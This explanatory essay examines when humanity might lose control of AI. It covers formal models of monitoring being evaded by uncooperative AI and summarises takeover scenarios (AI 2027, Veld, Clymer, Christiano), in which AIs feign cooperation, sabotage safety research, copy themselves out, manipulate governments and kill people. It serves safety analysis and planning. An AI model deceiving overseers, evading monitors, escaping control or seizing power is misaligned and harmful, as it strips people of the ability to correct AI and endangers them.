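### Will a trigger eventually come?

Stix and colleagues argue that society would probably not stay lucky. Every such system would have to avoid misalignment and serious malfunction for its whole working life, and nobody could prove in advance that it would. Each change in a system's abilities or access would renew the risk. They conclude that "every deployment is a roll of the dice" and that people should assume a trigger will come. That assumption is sensible for planning, but being unable to prove that systems are safe doesn't mean disaster will happen.

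If the chance of a trigger is *p* each year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 5% a year, that comes to 40% over ten years and 79% over 30. These totals fall a great deal if people can lower the yearly chance. The figures below are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real yearly chance.

| Yearly chance of a trigger | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Ever |
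|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every year | 40% | 79% | Certain |
| 1% every year | 10% | 26% | Certain |
| 5% at first, then a tenth lower each year | 28% | 38% | 40% |
| 5% at first, then half as high each year | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A trigger is certain to come eventually if its yearly chance never falls below some fixed level above zero. If the chance keeps shrinking fast enough, the trigger may never come. People could also end their vulnerability by withdrawing the AI's access. If they did so after three years at a 5% yearly chance, the total risk would be about 14%.

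The playbook recommends avoiding the state of vulnerability and, failing that, holding it in "perennial suspension" with monitoring, limits on what AI can do, and emergency plans. This advice makes sense only if reaching the state is not yet the point of no return. Carlsmith describes a similar condition, in which humanity's position depends on some mix of successful restrictions on AIs and the AIs' own choice not to seek power. People still have influence if the restrictions are what prevent AIs from taking power, because people can maintain or tighten them, but if only the AIs' restraint prevents it, people may already have lost control without any visible change.

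Stix and colleagues warn that people may not know which of these situations they are in, or whether the danger is suspended. Ten years without a trigger would be only modest evidence that the yearly risk is 1% rather than 5%, because the chance of such a decade is 90% at the lower risk and 60% at the higher. This calculation also assumes that triggers occur at random, which is more realistic for malfunctions than for hidden plans. An AI preparing for a treacherous turn would deliberately behave well, and a government that rewarded its good record with more access would be helping it prepare.

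## Mathematical models of how control is lost

A government misled by an AI's good record still has some time to find out and respond. How much time depends on how fast AI improves, how fast safety work improves and how much misbehaviour supervisors can see. Formal models compare these factors.

*AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* (Gardels, Noema, July 2026) quotes the simplest comparison of this kind, from Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Russell describes a loss-of-control transition, after which AI achieves its objectives whether or not people share them. An earlier transition, much harder to perceive, comes when the time left until then (*L*) is shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem (*S*), or *L* < *S*. Most of the people Russell talks to say that this earlier transition has already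 happened.

Suppose people will lose control of AI in four years but need six to solve the control problem. On their present course they will fail. They would have enough time if governments halved the speed of AI development, which would stretch the four years to eight, or if safety work went twice as fast, which would cut the six years to three. Passing Russell's earlier transition is therefore a warning and not strictly a point of no return.

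The longer the delay, the more safety work has to speed up. The required factor is *S*/*L*, which is 1.5 at the start. After two years without any change, two years remain for four years of work, so the factor is 2. After three years it is 3. As with the ball and the net, the last date for effective action depends on the means available. It is two years away if a government can at most double the pace of safety work, and three years away if it can at most triple it.

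Neither number is easy to estimate. Staff at AI companies tell Russell that they don't know how to solve the control problem, so *S* is largely a guess. The two numbers also affect each other, because AI does part of the safety work. If slowing AI to half speed deprived safety researchers of better tools and slowed them by a quarter, their work would take eight years instead of six, and the slowdown would only produce a tie.

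### Two pools of AI labour

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published a model in 2026 that centres on how supervising AI depends on AI's cooperation, because AI helps to build the tools that supervise it. David Johnston, the main author, divides the AI labour used to build new AI into two pools. Uncooperative labour is behaviour that a sufficiently mature later audit would flag as misbehaviour, and that tends to instil the same behaviour in later systems. Cooperative labour tends to pass on cooperation. The division applies to tasks rather than whole models, so a model that misbehaves in one task out of twenty counts as 5% uncooperative.

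The uncooperative pool grows in two ways. People and cooperative AI produce some uncooperative labour by accident, for example through training that generalizes badly. EleutherAI calls this accidental production leakage. Uncooperative AI also reproduces itself, perhaps by shaping the training of its successors. There is no leakage in the other direction, since mistakes rarely make a system more cooperative. To limit the pool, developers look for kinds of misbehaviour and fix them by retraining models or filtering their output. These fixes also prevent some new leakage.

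When supervision starts to fail, the failure makes further failures more likely. Cooperative AI builds monitoring tools while uncooperative AI works on evading them, so more uncooperative AI means less monitoring and more evasion. Developers then catch less of it, and the amount of uncooperative AI grows further. Monitoring also gets harder without deliberate evasion, because larger and faster systems have more ways to fail.

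In the equations, *u* is the uncooperative share of AI labour and *h* is human labour relative to AI labour. Leakage is *k*, and *r* is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour. *R* is the share of misbehaviour that developers have learned to repair. Without repairs, the new uncooperative labour would be

*G* = *k*(1 − *u* + *h*) + *r* × *u*

and total new labour is

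*F* = 1 − *u* + *h* + *r* × *u* − *d* × *R* × *G*

where *d* is the fraction of intercepted work that developers throw away instead of redirecting it to cooperative use. The uncooperative share moves towards its share of new production:

*u*′ = *g* × [(1 − *R*) × *G*/*F* − *u*]

Here *u*′ is the change in *u* while AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.7, and *g* reflects how fast new systems replace old ones. Human labour stays constant, so *h* halves whenever AI labour doubles.

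Three more equations describe supervision. They follow the problems that developers have documented but not repaired (*b*), the problems they have repaired (*s*) and the problems they can't see (*e*):

*b*′ = *m*(1 − *u* + *h*)/*F* − *f* × *b* − *b*

*s*′ = *f* × *b* − *s*

*e*′ = *c* + *a* × *m* × *u*/*F* − *e*

The repaired share *R* is *s*/(*b* + *s* + *e*). The last term in each line accounts for every stock shrinking relative to a growing amount of AI labour.

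| Quantity | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative share today, *u* | 5% | Audits and monitors find about 2.5%, and perhaps half goes unseen |
| Human labour relative to AI labour, *h* | 5 | AI speeds up developers by about 20% |
| Leakage, *k* | 6.2% | Keeps today's uncooperative share roughly steady |
| Self-propagation, *r* | 1 | Assumes that neither pool has an advantage |
| Speed of repair, *f* | 1.27 | Known misbehaviour in Anthropic's models halves in about four months |
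| Evasion compared with monitoring, *a* | 2 | A judgement that evaders try harder |
| Discarded fraction, *d* | 0.7 | A rough rule about filtering and retraining |
| Turnover, *g* | 1.75 | A major model release about every six months |
| Monitoring output, *m*, and new opacity, *c* | About 1 each | Audits keep catching half of misbehaviour while the uncooperative pool is small |

With these values, misbehaviour would rise as AI takes over its own development. People now supply five sixths of the labour, so uncooperative AI does less than 1% of all the work. About 5% of new labour is uncooperative, mostly because of leakage, and the uncooperative share holds steady. Once human labour is negligible, uncooperative AI does 5% of the work and produces more uncooperative AI in proportion. With the same rate of repair, 8% of new labour is then uncooperative, so the share climbs. If developers went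 on repairing 28% of misbehaviour, the share would settle at about 16%. But evasion lowers the repair rate to about 19%, so the share settles at about 25%, EleutherAI's central result.

### Drift without a handover

EleutherAI counts any share above 10% as high risk, though it concedes that the line is somewhat arbitrary. Starting from the central estimate, any one of these changes would be enough to bring the share down to about 10% or less:

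- Leakage is half as high as estimated.
- Uncooperative labour reproduces itself less than 70% as well as cooperative labour.
- Developers triple their monitoring relative to AI development, or monitoring turns out to be three times as effective.
- Developers repair known problems six times as fast.

Even extremely fast repair can't bring the uncooperative share below about 8%, because developers can only repair what they have found. A lower share today would not help in the long run, since the central path returns to the same level.

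This also means that, in the model, developers who tripled their monitoring after the share had reached 25% could still bring it back to about 10%, so passing 10% is not a point of no return. But the model describes a drift towards danger without locating the point where recovery becomes impossible, and it leaves out the things most likely to create such a point. A large uncooperative pool might sabotage or capture cooperative AI, which is why EleutherAI regards the model as less informative above 10%.

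On the central path, AI labour reaches parity with human labour after about a year. The uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years after parity and takes more than five years to pass 20%. EleutherAI also ran the model many times, varying seven uncertain quantities. Among the runs that ended above 20%, the median time from parity to passing 20% was about 1.4 years. The fastest quarter took no more than five months, and the slowest quarter took more than three years. Nothing special happens at parity, and no single handover decides the outcome, so developers would have to keep supervision working the whole time.

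The calendar times assume that AI labour doubles every five months. The equations measure time by the growth of AI labour, so a fast takeoff and a slow one follow the same curve at different speeds. This kind of model can show which quantities matter and whether a threshold exists, but estimating when it will be crossed requires a separate forecast of AI progress, such as the AI Futures timelines model.

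### Good and bad paths that look alike

Developers see only the misbehaviour they catch. If 8% of AI labour is uncooperative and audits catch 60% of it, they see a rate of 4.8%, the same as if 16% were uncooperative and audits caught 30%. In EleutherAI's sample, every good path has a bad counterpart whose observed rate stays within two percentage points of the good path's observed rate indefinitely.

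The observed rate of misbehaviour still helps predict the outcome. Overall, 35% of the sampled runs ended well, with the uncooperative share below 10%. Among runs with no more observed misbehaviour than today when AI labour equalled human labour, 60% ended well, compared with 29% of the rest. When AI labour reached five times human labour, the gap on the same test was wider, at 79% and 22%. A sudden jump in leakage, as in the AI 2027 scenario, would be easier to notice than a slow rise, because newly uncooperative AI needs time to develop ways of hiding. A watchful government would therefore often get a warning, but a clean record would never prove that AI was safe.

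EleutherAI has found support for one of the mathematical model's predictions, that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in the same AI model. Anthropic's published evaluations show this pattern. This is weak support, since anyone who thinks audits improve would expect the same. A harder test would be whether observed misbehaviour rises at an increasing rate as AI takes over development, which the model predicts will happen if policy doesn't change.

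The 25% figure deserves little weight because it rests on the assumption that all of today's misbehaviour is self-propagating, and hardly any of it is. If only a tenth were, the uncooperative pool would end up at about 1.5%. But leakage could rise as AI systems pursue more ambitious goals, and the kinds of misbehaviour that spread best could come to dominate the pool. Temporary swings add to the risk because a bad spell can do permanent damage, while a good spell brings little lasting safety. When EleutherAI added large swings in leakage and self-propagation, the share of runs that ended well fell from 35% to between 20% and 27%.

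Better measurement could narrow this range. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a short companion to the model, recommends that developers archive old AI models and test them again with new audits. Once new audits stop finding more misbehaviour in an old model, developers will know roughly how much there was and how much they missed at the time.

Other models also suggest that supervision has to keep improving. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), most simulated strategies ended with deceptive models that scored well on tests. Only combining improving evaluators with adapting tests produced significant gains on every measure. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies chains in which each AI supervises a stronger one. Every link must hold, so ten links that are each 90% reliable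 would all hold only 35% of the time.

### Tipping points in skill and law

A system with a tipping point fits the idea of a point of no return better, because undoing the cause may not undo the effect. Human skill could behave this way. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model people who delegate more work as AI improves and forget the skills they stop using:

*H*′ = *α*(*H* + 0.01)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *β* × *H* × *D*

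*H* is human skill on a scale from 0 to 1, *D* is the share of work people delegate, and *α* and *β* are the rates of learning and forgetting. The first term makes the loss hard to reverse. People who take back all their work with half their skill left relearn about 25 times as fast as people who have lost all of it. In simulations, skill stays above 80% of its maximum as long as AI performs below 80% of expert level, but falls to 59% when AI reaches 85% and to 16% when AI reaches 90%.

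The evidence for forgetting is better than the evidence for this cliff. In one study that Park and colleagues use, doctors who had used AI-assisted colonoscopy for 12 weeks found 21% fewer precancerous growths once the AI was gone. But the model's forgetting rate for each of four fields is based on a single observation. The model also fits school mathematics scores from 15 countries, but those scores track the spread of the internet and include no collapse.

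People who supervise AI may be especially likely to lose their skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automated systems erodes the abilities needed to do it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that automating routine work takes away the experience that juniors need to become experts. A company could therefore keep a human reviewer in every process and still, some years later, have nobody who could recognize a serious error.

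*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) finds a similar trap in the law. It models how a legal standard for effective human oversight responds to a measure of difficulty that rises as AI improves. In its baseline calibration, two different standards are stable when the difficulty is between 1.66 and 3.05. A legal system that starts with the first standard keeps it until the difficulty reaches 3.05, then loses it abruptly. Reducing the difficulty to 2.5 would not restore the first standard, because the second is also stable there. The difficulty would have to fall below 1.66.

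### When chance decides

The order of events can matter even if the starting conditions are identical. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that compete to be copied. Helping people reduces the number of copies a system gets. But technical failures sometimes disable many copies at once, and people prefer to restore the systems that helped them. AI's dependence on people can therefore favour helpful systems, if people can tell which systems are helpful and AI can't easily restore itself.

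In one set of simulations, AI can partly restore itself, and once it is abundant, the human population keeps growing only if at least 32% of AI activity helps people. The starting conditions don't determine the outcome, as two runs from the same state show. In the first, five early failures hold AI back, the human population grows, and the helpful share passes 32% in the fourth human generation. In the second, there is only one early failure, so AI outgrows people before enough of its activity is helpful, and the human population declines towards zero. In 52% of 1,000 runs, the helpful share reached the required level within ten generations, before AI outgrew people.

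In the model, there is also a long delay between losing control and seeing the result. In three simulated cases where people controlled which systems got copied and that control then ended, the average helpful share stayed at or above 87% throughout the next human generation, although it would eventually fall to 48%, 38% and 20%. The 20% is below the one-third share that people would need in that case. AI took a median of 12 to 45 human generations to get close to its final behaviour.

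People could still use much of that time. If they went back to rewarding helpful systems accurately enough, competition would favour helpfulness again, though recovery would take longer the more ground those systems had lost. So the end of direct control is not necessarily the point of no return in this model, even though it may come centuries before the harm. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

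### How late people might notice

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) model a race between AI capabilities and oversight in which each advance in AI speeds up the next. Developers devote a fixed share of AI labour to oversight. Whether oversight keeps pace in the long run depends on how much each kind of research gains from extra labour and how quickly its problems get harder. The size of the share determines the outcome only in one borderline case. A larger share can still delay the dangerous period, though, and in Russell's comparison a delay may be all that people need.

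Li and colleagues also calculate how soon an ideal observer could tell accelerating progress from steady progress, with a 5% chance of error. The observer sees every advance and knows both the starting pace and the acceleration to test for. If each advance improves AI software by 1%, the observer can tell after an average of 6.6 months, about ten months before capability in the model becomes infinite. If each advance doubles the software's quality, the observer can tell after about 17 months, less than two months before capability becomes infinite. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Real observers see product releases and incomplete test results instead of every advance, so they would probably notice later from the same kind of evidence.

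## Written scenarios and crisis exercises

The mathematical models represent developers and governments as rates of monitoring and repair. In practice, somebody has to bring a worrying test result to a meeting, and the people there have to decide whether it justifies giving up their lead over a rival. Written scenarios present such decisions in a story with dates, while in crisis exercises officials make the decisions themselves and the organizers observe what they choose.

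### The race ending

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published in April 2025. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each of its AI systems to build the next, with a Chinese rival, DeepCent, close behind. The plot splits in October 2027. In the "race" ending, which the writers found most plausible, OpenBrain continues development.

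| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| September 2027 | Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research, secretly works against OpenBrain. Safety researchers find signs of this and circulate a memo. |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks the memo. A committee of officials and company leaders votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 completes its successor, Agent-5, and designs it to protect Agent-4's interests. |
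| December 2027 | Agent-5 advises cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress. |
| 2028 | OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. By the end of the year, special economic zones produce a million new robots a month. |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs arrange a sham peace deal and hand over to a joint successor, Consensus-1. |
| Early 2030 | Robot factories spread into areas where people live. |
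| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors. |

In the story, December 2027 is "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. In August 2026, on the AXRP podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland also placed the point of no return in late 2027 or at the end of that year. The killing starts in mid-2030, about two and a half years after the point of no return. The gap is a few months shorter if the spread of factories into populated areas already counts as visible harm. It is slightly longer for OpenBrain's safety researchers, who run out of options when they lose the October vote. The committee has until December, when people could probably still "pull the plug" on Agent-5. Agent-5 decides against an open coup because of that risk.

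Most people's lives improve in the meantime. The AIs cure most diseases, end poverty and pay for a generous universal income. By 2029 everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity, but trust grows with every week that they don't. The public is already optimistic in December 2027 and GDP is soaring, whereas Kokotajlo's earlier essay suggested that economic growth might lag behind the loss of control.

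### Why the AI waits

AXRP host Daniel Filan asked why a superintelligence would need more than two years to take over. Lifland replied that the AI would lose very little by waiting. It would be confident that people won't take back control, and before killing anyone it would want to be extremely sure that its machines could keep it running without human labour. Lifland considers the few galaxies that move out of reach every year too small a share of the available resources to matter, though some people argue that an AI would hurry to avoid losing them. He also said that he and his co-authors didn't feel strongly about the number of years, adding, "I don't think we thought that much about the exact timing."

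The figure of two and a half years therefore deserves little weight, and the assumptions behind it matter more. One is that AI research speeds up much faster than construction. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander writes that sceptics expect a shortage of computing power to slow AI research, and building times and regulation to slow automation. The scenario rests on rejecting the first bottleneck, because smarter researchers can get more out of the same chips. Agent-5 therefore dominates Washington by the end of 2027 but needs until 2030 to build its robots. Building them in one year would shorten the gap to about a year. If both bottlenecks were severe, AI would improve and transform the economy gradually over decades, and governments would have far longer to react.

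The AI also faces no threat from rivals, because one American company is clearly ahead and the only comparable AI, DeepCent's, agrees to share the gains. Lifland said in August 2026 that a close race between several companies now looks more likely, and that the authors could probably have foreseen this.

The most questionable assumption is that nobody in power changes their mind. In its short summary, *AI 2027* says the AI has captured the US government so thoroughly that a shutdown is very unlikely. Yet in 2028 Agent-5 still needs human workers, whom it directs through phones and smart glasses as they build its factories. People have clearly lost the will to stop it by then, but they may still have the means. If an order to shut down the data centres would have worked until the end of 2028, the gap between the point of no return and visible catastrophe would be 18 months instead of 30 for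 a president who came to believe in the danger. Nobody gives that order in the story, and it might have failed, because Agent-5 already controls OpenBrain's computers and has a growing role in the armed forces.

The length of the gap between losing control and visible catastrophe is also uncertain. Lifland thinks it less than 50% likely that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, partly because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. If Consensus-1 had spared humanity, the public might have noticed the loss of control much later, or never.

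The order of events is easier to defend than the dates because, as Kokotajlo argued in his essay on GDP, an AI could probably win over a government sooner than it could rebuild industry.

### A warning in the newspapers

The memo about Agent-4 comes about three months before the last effective date. Researchers had noticed that Agent-4 did better at some safety research when they added random noise to its workings, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes also suggested it was thinking about deception and takeover. But the probes were prone to false alarms, and each finding could have had an innocent explanation.

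After the leak, Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The committee still votes to continue, because the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind, but two changed votes would have reversed the result. In November, China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development, but OpenBrain's leaders persuade the president that the US should not stop while it is winning.

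*AI 2027* illustrates a long gap between the point of no return and visible catastrophe, but in its scenario the researchers detect the problem in time and the public hears about it. The researchers fail to prevent the loss of control because their evidence isn't strong enough to outweigh the fear of losing to China.

In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer design, and people stay in control. Lifland said on AXRP that the authors had tried to write a hopeful ending in which a pause of two or three months was not enough to solve alignment, but they struggled to make the international politics realistic. (They don't recommend the slowdown ending as a plan, and the AI Futures Project has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*.)

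Kokotajlo has admitted that the ending is also flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. If it would have resisted successfully, the last date when people could have acted effectively was earlier than October, and possibly earlier than the memo. He made the admission in a comment on AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario by Steven Veld in which Agent-4 does resist.

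### An AI that cannot afford to wait

Veld also changes the race by putting two other American companies only a month behind OpenBrain, and competition for customers leads companies to release powerful systems sooner. In the early summer of 2027, one of these systems causes the deaths of four hospital patients. The system had removed a safety check on automated drug doses to make some software faster, although it was aware of the risk. Its developer withdraws it. Congress requires companies to submit their models for security testing and spends $1.5 billion on research into understanding and controlling AI. People are therefore readier to act when the memo about Agent-4 leaks, and the president orders a shutdown in late October.

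By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, and it soon hides more copies on computers around the world. In November it offers its services to governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen begin to use it. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over at only 10%, but an American AI will soon overtake them, so they try to push countries into a war that would weaken humanity's defences. An Iranian drone swarm attacks an American company's data centre, but the US limits its retaliation, and the two AIs settle for a deal that leaves people Earth and a quarter of space.

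Open conflict comes little more than two months after the memo, because an AI facing a stronger rival sees its position worsen every week it waits. Competition between AIs can thus shorten the gap, and in this story people never completely lose control. But the public doesn't learn what happened. The official account is that the worries about Agent-4 were exaggerated, even though it had helped bring the world close to war.

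Kokotajlo found the pace a bit too fast and the outcome a bit too optimistic, but took the scenario seriously because similar things happen quite often in his group's tabletop exercises. This is weak support because such exercises also informed *AI 2027*, and the players may share the assumptions of the people who run them.

An AI might also attack before it can survive without people, as in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, a 2025 story by AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer. He describes it as a nightmare and not a prediction. An AI named U3 appears cooperative while it secretly gains control of its developer's infrastructure. As Lifland recalls the plot, the AI releases a biological weapon and then gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to help it. The story takes about two years, so the gap between the point of no return and visible catastrophe must be shorter than that.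 U3 can attack while it still needs human workers because it can coerce the survivors. They would know what they were facing and would have some bargaining power while the AI needed them, but they would be negotiating after a catastrophe.

### Failure without a master plan

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a two-part failure that doesn't require a single AI with a plan. In the first part, AI becomes extremely good at pursuing whatever people can measure. For example, a police force wants fewer reported crimes, and its AI eventually achieves this by suppressing complaints. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures, but the system becomes too complex for them to correct. Meanwhile, they are getting richer, and experts disagree in good faith about whether things are going well. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when most people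 agree that something has gone wrong. As with gradual disempowerment, neither the point of no return nor the visible catastrophe has a clear date.

In the second part, some AI systems seek influence and behave well as long as this helps them gain it. They cause occasional small failures. If people are good at fixing these failures, they may never get a medium-sized warning that would justify expensive precautions. Eventually society relies on AI so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Christiano expects the collapse to come during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible.

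The gap could still be years long, although this seems to imply almost none. Preventing the collapse would require a large effort to reduce dependence on AI, which could take years. As with the asteroid mission, that effort would have to start years before the disaster to work, even though society could still recover from a failure in the meantime.

*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) describes a world in which AI runs factories and data centres and does most of the monitoring of other AI before anything bad happens. Even in Christiano's optimistic futures, AI systems acting together could take over, but people don't give them this power until they are confident that the systems won't try. Christiano expected that if the failures he described were real problems, clear experimental evidence would probably appear in advance. People could then recognize the danger before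 the handover, but they would still have to act on the evidence, which the committee in the race ending fails to do.

### Detail and probability

A story can't show how likely its outcome is, and adding detail makes the story less likely. *AI 2027* has to specify Agent-4's goals, for example, and Lifland puts the chance that it specifies them correctly at perhaps 10% or 20%. A takeover could still be likely, because many other stories end the same way.

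Choosing the most likely event at every step would not make a story realistic. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. Any single month will probably be uneventful, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is 67%. Lifland suspects that the story should have included more surprises.

Scenarios are better at testing whether a sequence of events makes sense. Scenario writers who worked through a misaligned AI's options concluded that it would usually do better to stay with its developer, although many people assume it would try to escape. The leading companies own most of the best chips, so an escaped AI would soon fall behind. One that stays can win its developer's trust, then the government's, and end up advising the most powerful people in the world. A government that watched only for escapes would miss an AI gaining influence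 this way.

### An attack from an unknown source

The research organization RAND has tested how officials might respond once the harm is visible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times from the spring of 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played the senior members of the US National Security Council and advised the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven who had held top posts, and the rest were analysts. The last session had 11 participants, all of them officials.

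In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, there were reports of similar attacks worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set one week later, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, spread around the world and were taking control of factories. The agents didn't communicate, and their motives were unknown.

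The players' preferred response depended on who they thought was responsible. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war that called for rapid mobilization to stop China from moving against Taiwan. They wanted a broad coalition that included China if the attackers were terrorists, and China's immediate help in locking down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. A government can hardly mobilize against a country while asking it for close cooperation, so acting on a wrong guess in the first week could ruin the right response a week later. The players found some measures that would make sense against any attacker, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

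This is a problem for any plan to wait for clear harm. The harm here is obvious on the first day, but officials take another week to learn that it comes from AI outside human control. If the agents doubled in number every two days, there would be 11 times as many by then.

Once they knew, the players in all four sessions wanted to counterattack, with options ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. RAND has examined such countermeasures in a separate study. The players thought the US lacked the plans and capabilities it would need, and many said that an effective response might be nearly impossible. Their pessimism partly reflects the premise, since the designers had spread the agents around the world before the players found out about them. The exercise is therefore not evidence of whether real AI systems could spread that far, or how quickly. Girven,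 also of RAND, describes the goal of the series as "not prediction but preparedness", and the exercise is better evidence of what officials would ask first and which tools they would find missing.

RAND has since published *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which reports a larger exercise in which 119 participants across ten sessions faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. That exercise is mainly about people misusing AI, so it has less bearing on a hidden loss of control. It would be more useful to repeat Robot Insurgency with players who can identify the attacker quickly, as Smith and colleagues suggest. If those players still reacted too late, faster attribution would not be enough, and governments would need shutdown plans and a channel to China ready before any attack.

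## Comparisons with epidemics, committed warming and hidden insolvency

RAND's exercise was fiction, but epidemics, ice sheets and banks offer real cases in which problems became serious long before the people who could have stopped them took action. Infections multiply while hardly anyone is counting them. An ice sheet may start an irreversible retreat centuries before the sea rises much. A bank can lose nearly all its owners' money and stay open until its customers ask for theirs. These cases can't show that AI will behave the same way, but researchers have measured how each one works, so we can ask whether AI shares the features that mattered.

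### An epidemic that few people were counting

The United States confirmed its first case of COVID-19 on 21 January 2020 and France on 24 January. At the time, most countries tested only people with symptoms who had recently travelled to China. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave* (Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2021) used a model of travel and infection to estimate the spread that tests missed. The virus was probably spreading locally in Italy, Britain, Germany and France by about the end of January. By 8 March, health authorities had detected roughly 9 in every 1,000 infections in the United States and 35 in every 1,000 in Europe.

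Physical evidence supports the model. *Molecular evidence of SARS-CoV-2 in New York before the first pandemic wave* reports that tests on stored samples from 3,040 patients found the virus in some taken as early as 25 January, a month before New York's first official case. American health departments had systems that tracked respiratory illness, but *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19* explains that these showed nothing unusual early on because so many people had seasonal flu.

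An undetected epidemic is dangerous because it compounds so quickly. If cases double every three days, they double about 4.7 times in two weeks, which multiplies them by about 25. An outbreak that has reached 1% of its ceiling, the largest number of people it could ever infect, would therefore reach about 25% after a two-week delay. In reality, growth slows near the ceiling because fewer people remain to be infected. The last column below assumes that the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of people already infected.

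| Day | Steady doubling every three days | Growth that slows near the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days earlier | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Today | 1% | 1% |
| 7 days later | 5% | 5% |
| 14 days later | 25% | 20% |
| 21 days later | Over 100% | 56% |

The two columns are almost identical until a week from today. Someone with only the early figures can't tell where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

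### What a week was worth in England

England introduced voluntary social distancing on 17 March 2020 and a mandatory lockdown on 24 March. In *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) simulated the effect of introducing both measures earlier. There were 74% fewer confirmed cases by 1 June in the simulation with both measures one week earlier, and 93% fewer with both two weeks earlier.

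These numbers follow almost entirely from the growth rate. Before the measures took effect, cases grew by about 21% a day, which multiplies them by 3.8 in a week and by 14 in two weeks. Starting the measures a week earlier therefore leaves 1/3.8 of the cases, or 26%, and starting two weeks earlier leaves 7%.

Delay also made the lockdown longer. Cases had been doubling in less than four days, but under lockdown they fell by only about 4% a day and took 17 days to halve. At those rates, each day of uncontrolled growth takes nearly five days of lockdown to reverse, and a week's growth takes about 33. The result was similar in the simulation, where starting a week earlier would have brought new cases as low after 35 days of full lockdown as they were after 69.

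Estimates of the lives lost to the delay are less certain. Arnold and colleagues estimated that acting a week earlier would have prevented about 34,000 deaths, but they assumed that a fixed share of confirmed cases would die, and lockdown would probably have protected care homes less than the rest of the population. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* estimates that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in the first wave from 48,600 to 25,600, a difference of 23,000. The public inquiry into the pandemic also settled on about 23,000 avoidable deaths.

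The last date for effective action against Covid-19 in the UK depended on the aim. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, the British governments could no longer avoid a mandatory lockdown by the time they first considered one, so they had missed the last date for avoiding it without noticing. The last date for bringing the epidemic under control came later, since the lockdown did turn growth into decline. In the same model that gives 48,600 deaths, waiting one more week would have raised the number to 132,800, with a plausible range of 92,000 to 181,000. The lockdown was late, but it still saved perhaps 84,000 lives compared with waiting another week.

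Missing data explains only part of the delay. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* attributes it to poor testing, but also to a lack of urgency despite clear signs that the virus was spreading globally, and a widespread belief that the UK was well prepared. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought. Mandatory lockdown began more than a week later, and at England's rate of growth cases multiply more than sixfold in ten days.

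### Why people underestimate doubling

People tend to misread growth even when they have the numbers. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans in March 2020 to guess how many coronavirus cases their country had had on each of the past five days. The average guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Participants had failed to see how fast cases were accelerating. They hadn't simply dismissed the virus as rare, since their early guesses were too high.

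In another of the experiments, everyone learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days. Half then guessed the number 15 days ahead in one go, while the others worked towards it in three-day steps. Those who took the steps gave final estimates 173% higher and were more supportive of social distancing and a lockdown. Earlier research had found this bias very hard to correct, even among people who were good at mathematics, but this simple exercise helped. The participants were members of the public answering questions online, so the experiments don't show whether a cabinet with scientific advisers would make the same mistake, or whether correcting it would have led to an earlier lockdown.

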